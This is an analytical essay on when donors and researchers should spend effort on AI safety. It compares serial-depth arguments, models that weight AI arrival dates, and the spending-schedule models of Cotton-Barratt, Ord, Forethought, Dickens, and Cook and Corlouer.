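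In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, recirculated Ord's essay and invited readers to vote on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth since 2014, at the expense of research. One reader, Mjreard, thought the movement still lacked the talent and power it needed and had repeatedly drained resources from projects that were helping it grow. He was wary of being too confident, because this meant questioning "a pretty marked success". Another wished the movement had invested in growth the way the School for Moral Ambition has, which persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. A third, Clara Torres Latorre, said her answer rested largely on her view that people with short timelines have too much influence on the discussion.

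With hindsight, recruiting researchers in 2015 left enough time for them to contribute. A newcomer who started training that year and became productive in 2017 could have done nearly ten years of work by now, including all the years since ChatGPT, when researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Much of the direct work that recruiting displaced would have gone into methods that nobody uses today. This supports Ord's advice for the decade in which he gave it.

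A newcomer who starts in 2026 may have ten years before transformative AI arrives, or none, so the same advice applies much less strongly to new recruits. It still applies to growth that produces results quickly. The 2,000 fellows finishing their programmes this year already have some training. An experienced researcher who can help several of them become productive within months may add more than she would by working alone, even if transformative AI is only two years away.

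## Work that cannot be compressed into a short time

Ten new researchers can test ten methods at once, but they can't take the second step of a project before they know how the first turned out. Serial depth is the number of research steps that people must do one after another, however large the staff or budget. A project takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

A project can need a great deal of labour even though almost none of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. Reading a million chatbot conversations for signs of deception might take fifty researcher-years, but 5,000 people could finish it in under a week. By contrast, ten simple two-month experiments, each designed using the result of the previous one, take twenty months even if they keep one person only half busy.

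In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compares such research to a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next. He also refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects, known for the rule that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of people who understand the work, and a larger team has more to coordinate. Going from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 10 to 45. Doubling the staff near the end therefore saves much less than half the remaining time.

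Some work cannot be compressed into a short time, which Ord saw as a reason to do some research before the final year. Cook and Corlouer's spending model has a parameter for this. But Ord was less sure about this consideration than about any of his others. Examples from business suggested a lead time of "a couple of years at most", and he did not know whether the benefit of starting early outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem. When Ord wrote, a donor who expected AI in 2040 could allow for that lead time and still wait more than twenty years. A donor who now expects transformative AI in 2028 is already within it.

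### A six-stage example

Suppose a safety method needs six stages of research. Each stage takes a month of thinking and then a month of experiment, and the next stage depends on the result. Human researchers need 12 months. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast while the experiments take as long as before, the total time in months is

T = 6 × (1/s + 1)

When s is 10, the project takes 6.6 months. If the late window before transformative AI lasts six months, the project won't finish in time. Even speeding up the thinking a hundredfold (s = 100) only cuts the total to 6.06 months, because the experiments alone take six.

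Any part of the chain of work that doesn't fit in the window must be done before it opens, whatever the budget. In this case, the researchers would have to start at least six weeks before the window opens, to do the first month of thinking and half of the first experiment at the old speed. If the window lasted only three months, they would have to start more than seven months before it.

A rich donor can sometimes get around this by running experiments in parallel. If the first experiment has three likely results, she can pay for three versions of the second, one for each result, and run them alongside the first. This saves a month, so the project takes 5.6 months and fits in the time available. The cost rises steeply if she does this at every stage, because running all six experiments at once would require 243 versions of the last one. This approach also fails if the first experiment has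 a result that nobody foresaw.

### Soares's argument from serial time

Some researchers think alignment depends on chains much longer than this. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022), who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the field will run short of serial time rather than people. He was responding to researchers who defended work that makes AI more capable because they thought it helps alignment even more.

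He offered a simplified model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years guarantees failure, even if doing so gets all 900 researcher-years of parallel work done.

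Soares considered research that needs new concepts or a theory of minds to be largely serial. He thought that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a large field could hardly get through them in five years, and he expected the field to have a handful of years at best after the first rough AGI. He considered studying the behaviour of existing AI to be largely parallel, because many people can make observations at once.

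A commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could work on it in parallel once someone did. A further comment said that researchers may need to do parallel work before they know which serial work is worth doing.

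Eight years earlier, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had accepted that serial work has some advantages over parallel work, but expected "the sheer quantity of extra high-quality work" to outweigh them. They thought that in a slow takeoff the danger would become obvious to the public, and that society might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A slower takeoff would also leave time to do more of the extra work in series.

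The two sides disagree about whether parallel work can replace serial work. In Soares's model it can't, so even a hundred times as many researchers would not finish the four long pieces. If serial work only raises the chance of success, enough work of other kinds could make up for a lack of it. Neither side measured anything. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration, though he considered it optimistic, and the hundredfold increase is a guess that depends on a slow takeoff.

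Even if Soares is right, his model is little help to a donor who expects transformative AI in two years. Research that takes 25 years won't finish in time even if she funds it now, so the model is mainly a reason to delay AI. Research that must be done in sequence affects the timing of her spending most when it takes between a few months and a few years, because it can finish in time if she funds it now but not if she waits.

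AI might also shorten the long chains. Soares's 25 years consist largely of thinking and training new people to think differently, and thinking is the part of the six-stage example that AI speeds up. One of his commenters hoped people could use aligned AI of about human ability to help align the next system, and so on. This works only if each round of alignment finishes before developers build the next system.

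### What AI has compressed so far

The clearest examples of AI shortening expert work come from formal proof, in which people or AI agents write out every step of an argument so that a computer program can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long, and Axiom's staff and their AI agents produced the checked version in 24 days.

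Software has seen a similar change. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

These projects also have serial depth. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps how 30,298 theorems and definitions depend on each other in an AI-built proof of part of the same classification. Half of them rest on chains of at most two earlier results, but the final theorem is at the end of a chain of 458. Even a chain that long is no obstacle if the steps are quick. It takes 38 years if each step takes a month, but 24 days if each takes 75 minutes.

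Nie and colleagues also tested how much extra agents help. On one theorem, using up to ten agents at once cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a speedup of about 4.2 times, and used 45.7% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). If the speedup fell short of tenfold only because some steps had to wait for others, then about 15% of the work had to be done in sequence, and even an unlimited number of agents would have needed about eight hours.

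Formal proof suits AI unusually well because errors do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. Alignment researchers have no such program to check whether an AI will still behave well when it is powerful enough to resist correction. If they can find out only through a month-long experiment, each wrong guess delays them by a month.

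The agents also had a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to guide them, which Andrew Wiles had published in 1995. Anthropic contrasts its checking of this known result with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. That work makes it more plausible that AI could speed up theoretical alignment research, at least where researchers can state their questions precisely.

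Stating the question is often the hard part. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. When Nie and colleagues had an AI reviewer compare the formal statements with one of their source texts, the reviewer sent back 11 of the 14 sections at least once. Elsewhere, the agents stalled on a definition until a person read the original proof and found a misprint.

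Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They write for a company that sells verification, but the reviews in *FormaTheoria* support their argument. Deciding what to prove is harder in alignment, where nobody has a formal definition of an AI that pursues the aims people intend.

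A donor can therefore leave some checkable work until late, such as proving that the software protecting an AI company's models has no known type of flaw. The proof records are much weaker evidence of how quickly AI could finish research that depends on human judgement or slow experiments.

### Tasks bound to calendar time

Long training runs are one source of delay. If researchers want to know whether a safety method still works after three months of training, they have to wait three months. A six-month window allows two attempts, with no time to study the first result before starting the second. More chips can shorten a run up to a point. Researchers can also use smaller models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

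How long a deployed system must be watched depends on the failure researchers are looking for. If an AI completes three million tasks without a certain error, researchers can be about 95% confident that the error occurs less than once in a million similar tasks. A company with millions of users might collect that evidence in a day. It would need much longer to learn whether people who rely on an AI for a year stop noticing its mistakes, or whether an agent that has managed a firm's accounts for months starts to misuse its access. More users would give the company more cases to study, but each case would still take months or a year to observe.

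Institutions need time to earn trust. An organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour has to persuade companies to give it access to secret systems, and governments to act on its findings. It earns their trust partly by keeping secrets and being right over many cases. AI could write a new organisation's procedures in an afternoon, but the organisation would still need time to build a record of keeping its promises. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that organisations also take time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and gain legitimacy with outsiders.

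Manifund, which helps donors fund projects, thinks donors also need practice. They learn by looking back at which grants worked, and Manifund doubts that a donor can move quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones. If a grant pays for a year of work, a donor with two years left can learn from only one completed round before choosing the next. Manifund offers no data on how much this practice improves later grants, and it has an interest in the answer because it suggests in the same post that a large donor give it $100 million to distribute. AI could evaluate old grants faster than people, but only once the projects have produced results.

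An early start helps with some of these delays more than others. Researchers cannot train or observe a near-transformative system before it exists, but they can rehearse on present models, build the equipment they will need, and agree in advance what to do after each likely result. This preparation saves thinking time in the late window but does not shorten the runs.

Testing organisations and donors can start building track records now. Much of what they gain will still be useful if AI takes an unexpected form, because a reputation for honest testing doesn't depend on how developers build their systems. An organisation founded only when it is needed would have to ask companies to share their most secret work with people they don't know.

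## Uncertain arrival dates and the case for preparing for early ones

A testing organisation that opens in 2028 is too late if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but it could still help if AI arrives in 2030 or 2045. The same applies to a research result, a trained researcher or a safety tool, as long as it stays useful. A donor who doesn't know the arrival date can value such work by adding up what it would achieve in every scenario where it is ready in time.

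### Adding up the possible arrival dates

Let T be the date when transformative AI arrives, and p(T) the probability density for that date. Let m(T) be the marginal effect of research, meaning how much one more unit of finished work would raise the chance of success if AI arrived at T. A unit of lasting work done at time t is then worth

V(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ p(T) × m(T) dT

The integral starts at t because the work has no effect if AI arrived before then. Doing the same work a year later removes a year of possible arrival dates from the integral without adding any, so waiting can't make the work more valuable.

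Alignment work has diminishing returns, so an extra unit makes more difference if transformative AI arrives early, when people will have done less of it. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, then m(T), the difference an extra unit makes if AI arrives at T, is proportional to 1/R(T), where R(T) is all the relevant work anyone will have done by T.

In the invented example below, AI may arrive in two, five or fifteen years. The last three columns show each arrival date's share of the value of one extra researcher-year done today, under different assumptions about returns. The shares are rounded.

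| AI arrives in | Probability | Researcher-years done by then | Share of value, constant returns | Share, square root | Share, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 4,000 | 20% | 37% | 54% |
| 5 years | 30% | 10,000 | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| 15 years | 50% | 40,000 | 50% | 29% | 14% |

With logarithmic returns, the least likely date accounts for more than half the value of working today. Work done three years from now comes too late for that date, so it is worth only 46% as much as work done today.

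This calculation leaves out nearsightedness. We can include it by multiplying each term by the relevance factor n, which depends on both when people do the work and when AI arrives. Suppose today's work has an n of 0.8 if AI comes in two years, 0.5 if it comes in five and 0.2 if it comes in fifteen. Work done three years from now is too late if AI comes in two years, but has an n of 0.8 if it comes in five and 0.3 if it comes in fifteen. Today's work is then worth about twice as much as the later work. If the donor lowers their estimate of the chance of arrival in two years from 20% to 5%, and adds those 15 percentage points to the fifteen-year date, working today and waiting three years are almost equally good.

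The example also counts only human work. Suppose AI labour adds the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years shortly before transformative AI arrives, whatever the date. The three totals become 104,000, 110,000 and 140,000. Because these are so similar, the two-year date's share under the logarithm falls to 23%, close to its probability. The extra researcher-year today also loses more than 90% of its value. A fast takeoff could leave no time to use so much AI labour, and the original figures would then be more accurate.

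Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, derives a similar integral for a single AI company during an 18-month takeoff. Each unit of safety knowledge in his model reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so its value at time t is the danger still ahead:

A(t) = ∫ₜ^T λ(v) dv

Here λ is the chance of catastrophe per month, and T is the end of the takeoff. Gan starts from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, when safety research gets 5% of the company's computing power. Raising that share to a constant 14.8%, by taking computing power from customers, lowers the chance to about 58%. Concentrating the extra safety work near the beginning lowers it to 51% for the same loss of services to customers. This is partly because early computing power is worth less to customers, who would be using weaker models. Gan also assumes in the main scenario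 that safety knowledge stays fully useful as AI becomes more capable, which favours early work.

### The direct model and the growth model

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, compared early and late arrival. He counted roughly human-level AI within 20 years as "soon" and AI 20 to 70 years away as "later". He left out longer waits because work done in 2015 would probably matter less if AI took that long to arrive.

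Early and late arrival may call for different work. If AI arrives soon, researchers might assume a particular kind of AI and try to make at least that kind safe. If it arrives later, they have time to look for a more general solution and to recruit people who need decades to reach senior positions.

Cotton-Barratt's direct model assumes that an extra unit of work has no effect on how much work other people do. With S for soon and L for later, the value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival is

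v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is the relevance factor, and r is the total relevant work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work adds less when the total is larger.

That 1/r comes from the same logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt derives it by assuming that a problem is solved once people have put in D units of work, and that D is equally likely to fall anywhere between x and y on a logarithmic scale. The chance of solving it with z units is then log(z/x)/log(y/x), and one more unit adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)). He left out the ln(y/x) term because it makes little difference when comparing problems. Even if the difficulty of one problem might span six orders of magnitude and the other only three, the result changes by a factor of two.

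He then asked researchers at the institute for estimates.

| Ratio | What it compares | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of soon against later | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work on later against soon | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Past work on later against soon | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

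Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work preparing for early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as one preparing for late arrival, even though the researchers thought late arrival was more than four times as likely.

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If people have done 200 researcher-years on a problem and someone adds two, the total is 1% larger, and the model has it stay 1% larger than it would have been at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 10,000. The eventual totals therefore drop out, along with relevance, and past work (h) takes their place:

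v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. The ratio of 3 still favours early arrival, because the problem of late arrival had already received three times as much work, so a new researcher-year added a smaller percentage to it. But this does not make up for the lower probability of early arrival.

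The results differ because an extra researcher-year remains one researcher-year in the direct model but grows with the field in the growth model. In the direct model, it therefore matters a tenth as much if the final total is ten times larger. A technical paper that few people build on is closer to the direct model, while a course that trains future teachers is closer to the growth model, at least until the field stops growing. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models as extremes and expected the truth to be between them.

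### How much depends on the assumptions

Five to eight colleagues at one institute supplied all the numbers, and the eight who estimated the probabilities had discussed them first. In the direct model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. In the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. No one person necessarily held such extreme views on every question, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

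The result also assumes logarithmic returns. If success in alignment instead grows with the square root of total work, as Wagner-Döbler's study of young fields suggests it might, ten times as much work reduces the value of an extra unit by a factor of only about 3.2. The direct model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, so preparing for early arrival is about as valuable as preparing for late arrival. The growth model gives about 0.2, because a 1% increase is now worth more when the total is larger. The case for preparing for early arrival therefore holds only if returns diminish about as fast as logarithmic returns do, unless early arrival is more likely than those researchers thought.

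The logarithm also assumes that an extra unit of work always has some chance of success, which may not be true. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine labour. Nobody can finish it with 500 units, however easy the puzzle is. If making AI safe also requires some minimum amount of work, and people cannot do it all before an early arrival, extra work would achieve nothing in that case, even though it is the most neglected one. Soares's argument that alignment needs decades of serial research has the same implication.

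Uncertainty about the size of the future field also weakens the case for preparing for early arrival, because it raises the expected value of work on late arrival. Marginal value is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total number of researcher-years, so the expected value depends on the average of 1/r, which is determined mostly by the small totals. If the total is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average total is 5,050, but an extra year is worth as much as if the total were known to be 198. A donor who expects a huge field by 2040 should therefore allow for a chance that it shrinks after years without a disaster.

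Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so an exceptional opportunity to prepare for late arrival could easily be better than an ordinary one to prepare for early arrival. He thought the models weakly supported more work on early arrival, partly because he suspected that people avoided it. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for a scenario that will probably never happen and will look foolish afterwards.

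### What success is worth in different years

The models above treat a success as equally valuable whenever it comes. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor challenged this assumption in Forethought's January 2026 note. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is. For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. In the integral, we would multiply p(T) × m(T) by the value of the future for each arrival date.

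Forethought considers three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research and development:

- **2027.** A leading American company very probably builds transformative AI, mainly through fast improvements in software. Governments and most industries have adopted little AI by then. The safety community is rich but can't spend most of its money effectively, and it has little time to use AI labour before superintelligence arrives.
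- **2035.** America probably still leads, but China might, and today's leading companies may have lost their position. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as the systems of early 2026, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- **2045.** America and China are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn and save, and it may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during a slower takeoff.

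To compare the value of these futures, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities, assuming that AI does not take over. Each probability applies only if the previous conditions are met, and they used the product of the four as the future's value. The table lists Taylor's estimates first.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't seize nearly all power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
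| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| People reflect well and reconcile their values | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. The note summarises this as 30% to 50%. Both think 2027 carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power, while 2045 gives authoritarian governments more influence. The note mistakenly gives the product of Taylor's probabilities for 2045 as 0.14. They multiply to about 0.16, so her advantage for 2035 over 2045 should be about 75% instead of the stated 93%.

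Their main result is small compared with the effect of diminishing returns. If total safety work grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese estimated for technical staff, there will be about 4.6 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. With logarithmic returns, the same extra work would then reduce risk 4.6 times as much if transformative AI arrives in 2027 as it would if AI arrives in 2035. Even if the future is worth 50% more with the later arrival, the extra work is still worth about three times as much with the earlier one.

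A funder's resources can grow in the meantime. Over eight years, growth of 10% to 25% a year would multiply them by 2.1 to 6, enough to cancel most or all of that threefold advantage. A researcher can't save this year's labour until 2035. This fits Forethought's advice that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, and funders on timelines closer to 2035. Forethought also doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2027, because new projects need time to hire and train people. By 2035 there may be more projects to fund, and possibly AI researchers for hire.

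Forethought gives different advice to people trying to improve a future in which AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups. This work helps only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. Forethought therefore tentatively recommends that these people plan for timelines of ten years or more.

Longer timelines may also leave less risk to reduce, since governments and other donors will have had longer to act. But Forethought acknowledges that short timelines may be safer than they look, because today's models learn from human writing and understand human values well, and a later kind of AI might not.

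MacAskill and Taylor are more confident in the idea of weighing the value of the future than in their numbers. They call several of their estimates "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. Before doing the calculation, they expected the longest timelines to lead to the best futures.

Donors still have to multiply their leverage in each scenario by its probability. If a donor thinks transformative AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035, that difference in probability outweighs a 50% difference in the value of the future. Direct work aimed at 2027 has become harder to justify since January 2026, because a researcher who starts in December has about one year left instead of nearly two.

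### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord advises against committing to any one of these dates. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival sooner than that and a 10% chance of arrival later.

Ord argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of arrival dates. Individual forecasters' distributions are also wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so a plan that assumed arrival in 2030 would ignore most of his distribution.

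Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. He worries that professionals who work on AI risk may have gone further and are betting on early arrival, although he isn't sure, because he can't see all their work.

The logarithmic rule can be used to calculate the point beyond which too much effort goes to early arrival. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 20%, and that work aimed at early arrival is useless if AI comes late, and vice versa. Researchers can do 1,000 researcher-years of work before the early date. If AI comes late, other people will do 3,000 more. The chance of success is highest when 800 researcher-years, a fifth of the combined 4,000, go to early arrival. Today's researchers should then devote 80% of their effort to a case they consider 20% likely, because later researchers can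 work only on late arrival.

If recruiting means that each researcher-year people now spend preparing for late arrival brings about three researcher-years of that work, the best share of effort for early arrival falls to 40%. A field that mostly does direct work on current models could therefore be hedging sensibly if there is no recruiting effect, but betting too heavily on early arrival if there is one.

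The balance of past work has probably shifted as well. In 2015, the median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival. Safety researchers now spend much of their time on present-day models, so that ratio may have reversed. If it has, the growth model values work on early arrival at only 0.33 times as much as work on late arrival, even when the two are equally likely.

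But Ord's estimate that a five-year book project keeps 80% of its expected value may make long projects look too attractive. The estimate is correct if a finished book would be equally valuable whatever the arrival date. If early arrival offers more leverage, a project that misses it loses a share of the expected value larger than the probability of early arrival. In the table of arrival dates above, the two-year date has a 20% probability but accounts for 54% of the value under a logarithmic value function. Ord partly accepts this point, writing that present neglect makes direct work now more valuable, sometimes by more than slower projects lose from the risk of finishing too late.

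A commenter on Ord's essay thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expected work for early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, more so than work for late arrival would be if AI came early. If he is right, the example above, in which neither kind of work transfers, understates the case for preparing for early arrival.

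Ord's picture of 2035 gives a reason to doubt that such work would transfer easily. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. People who had warned of imminent danger might have lost their credibility. Cotton-Barratt mentioned this last risk in 2015 but thought people could guard against it.

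Another commenter disputed that the field was hedging well. He thought it did too much alignment research and too little to delay AI, given that alignment is least likely to succeed if AI comes soon. He added that research on problems other than alignment usually assumes there will be time to solve them. If he is right, counting the people who expect early arrival would not show how well the field has prepared for it.

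In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord still gave 2038 as his median, although he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). He accepted that work for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected. But he said a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to the risk of being late and still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good. The November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 implies a larger loss for many projects, especially those meant to finish before AI takes over the research.

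Some preparations are useful across many possible arrival dates for transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends putting these first, including safety research, evaluation standards and systems for monitoring AI. It also warns that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. A standard that takes four years to agree on would be useful if transformative AI arrives in 2031 or 2040, but it would not be ready for an arrival in 2028.

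Ord would rather have people specialise than have everyone prepare for every date. People who can achieve something now would keep doing so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years would take it. Cotton-Barratt had also suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival. A donor can fund both, but a researcher who attempts both may finish neither in time.

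## Models that calculate a spending schedule

A donor who funds preparation for both early and late arrival of transformative AI still has to decide how much to spend this year. Several people have tried to calculate this by choosing a probability distribution for the arrival date, assuming a relationship between spending and safety, and searching for the schedule with the highest expected value. Their results for the next few years range from spending nothing to spending 35% of the fund a year. Most of that range comes from differences in a few assumptions, which a donor can compare with her own beliefs.

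### One decision per decade

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) uses a mathematical model to test the intuition that donors should spend faster when AGI is near. The model assumes that all AI safety donors act together. Once a decade for two centuries, they choose how much money to spend on safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it friendly. Both unknowns follow a log-normal distribution, in which half the median is as likely as twice the median and the true value could differ from the median by a factor of ten.

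If the donors have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero. They therefore choose the schedule that maximises

Σₖ pₖ × F(Xₖ) × log(Mₖ)

Here pₖ is the chance that AGI arrives in decade k, Xₖ is total research spending by then, F(Xₖ) is the chance that this is enough, and Mₖ is the money left.

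Surveys at the time suggested a median date of about 2050. On that timeline, donors spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, about 3% a year once they are within a few decades of the median, and less after it. If the median is a hundred years away, they spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI has not arrived. The rate falls after the median because, under a log-normal distribution, a long wait without AGI suggests that the remaining wait will be long too.

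The rates stay low partly because donors in this model want money left over. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value and donors sought only to minimise the chance of extinction. They spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions spent everything at once. Dickens dropped that version because donors with nothing else to buy would obviously spend a lot on safety. One reader objected that if friendly AGI secures an enormous future, the donors' remaining money hardly affects how good that future is. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI, and that he preferred the new version because shorter timelines still led to faster spending even when money had other uses.

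The logarithm also has the technical problem that the best schedule depends on the unit of money, because extinction counts as zero. The natural logarithm of a billion dollars is 20.7 if donors count in dollars and 6.9 if they count in millions. Spending 30% of the money reduces the logarithm by 0.36 either way, which is 1.7% of the first figure and 5.2% of the second. Donors who count in dollars would therefore give up more money for the same improvement in safety.

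Five years later Dickens made the opposite assumption about leftover money. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, planned the spending of his own charitable fund on the basis that his money will not matter after the singularity. Early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts are better informed. Since he doesn't know which advantage is greater, he would give equal amounts every year if he knew the date. If arrival in five years and in ten years were equally likely, he would spread half the fund over five years and half over ten. That means giving away 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share for year T is

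D(T) = ∫ p(t)/t dt, from T to the last year considered

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. With a median of seven years, he gives about 20% of the original fund in the first year and less in each later year. This is a rule for spreading gifts and includes no estimate of what they achieve.

### How money becomes research and influence

Cook and Corlouer also give no value to money left over, but they model what the spending buys. Their single funder decides at every moment how many millions of dollars a year to spend on research (x_R) and on influence over AI developers (x_I). Three equations give the rates at which money M, research R and influence I change:

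M′(t) = r(t) × M(t) − x_R(t) − x_I(t)

R′(t) = x_R(t)^η_R × R(t)^α_R + λ_R × R(t)

I′(t) = x_I(t)^η_I × I(t)^α_I × c(t) + λ_I × I(t)

The table gives the meaning of each symbol and Cook's estimates, with research before influence where a row covers both.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(0) | Money for AI safety in 2022 | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| r(t) | Yearly growth of unspent money | 20%, falling to 8.5% | 5–40%, later 3–15% |
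| η_R, η_I | How far faster spending raises output | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1–0.6, 0.1–0.5 |
| α_R, α_I | Whether the existing stock makes more of it cheaper (above 0) or dearer (below 0) | 0, 0.3 | −1.5 to 1, −0.75 to 1 |
| λ_R, λ_I | Yearly change in the stock without new spending | −0.03, −0.25 | −0.2 to −0.01, −3 to −0.15 |
| c(t) | Influence per unit of spending, with 2015 as 1 | 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 | eventually 0.001–0.1 |

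Spending $100 million a year on research adds about 4 units a year, and spending $1 billion adds about 8. Influence becomes more expensive as companies, governments and other groups compete for it. By Cook's estimates, a unit will eventually cost thirty times as much as in 2022. On the other hand, people who already have influence can get more of it cheaply, because others trust them. (The published influence equation has a minus sign before λ_I, although λ_I is already negative. The plus sign here makes influence fade, as they intended.)

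Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S(t) = (γ × R(t)^ρ + (1 − γ) × I(t)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight on research, γ, is 0.6, and ρ determines how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and when ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. Cook set ρ to 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical but that solving it in practice would require influencing developers. With these values, 50 units each of research and influence give a preparedness of 50, while 100 units of research and no influence give only 18.

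The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−l × (S(t) − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%, and l is the steepness of the curve. Extra preparation raises the chance most when it is around 50%, and little when it is close to zero or near certainty. Cook and Corlouer defined three levels of difficulty by choosing the steepness and the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The last two columns follow from those choices.

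| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Steepness l | Gain from one more unit of preparedness | Extra units needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.2 | 3.8 percentage points | 5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 |

The funder maximises the chance of success, averaged over arrival dates:

U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt
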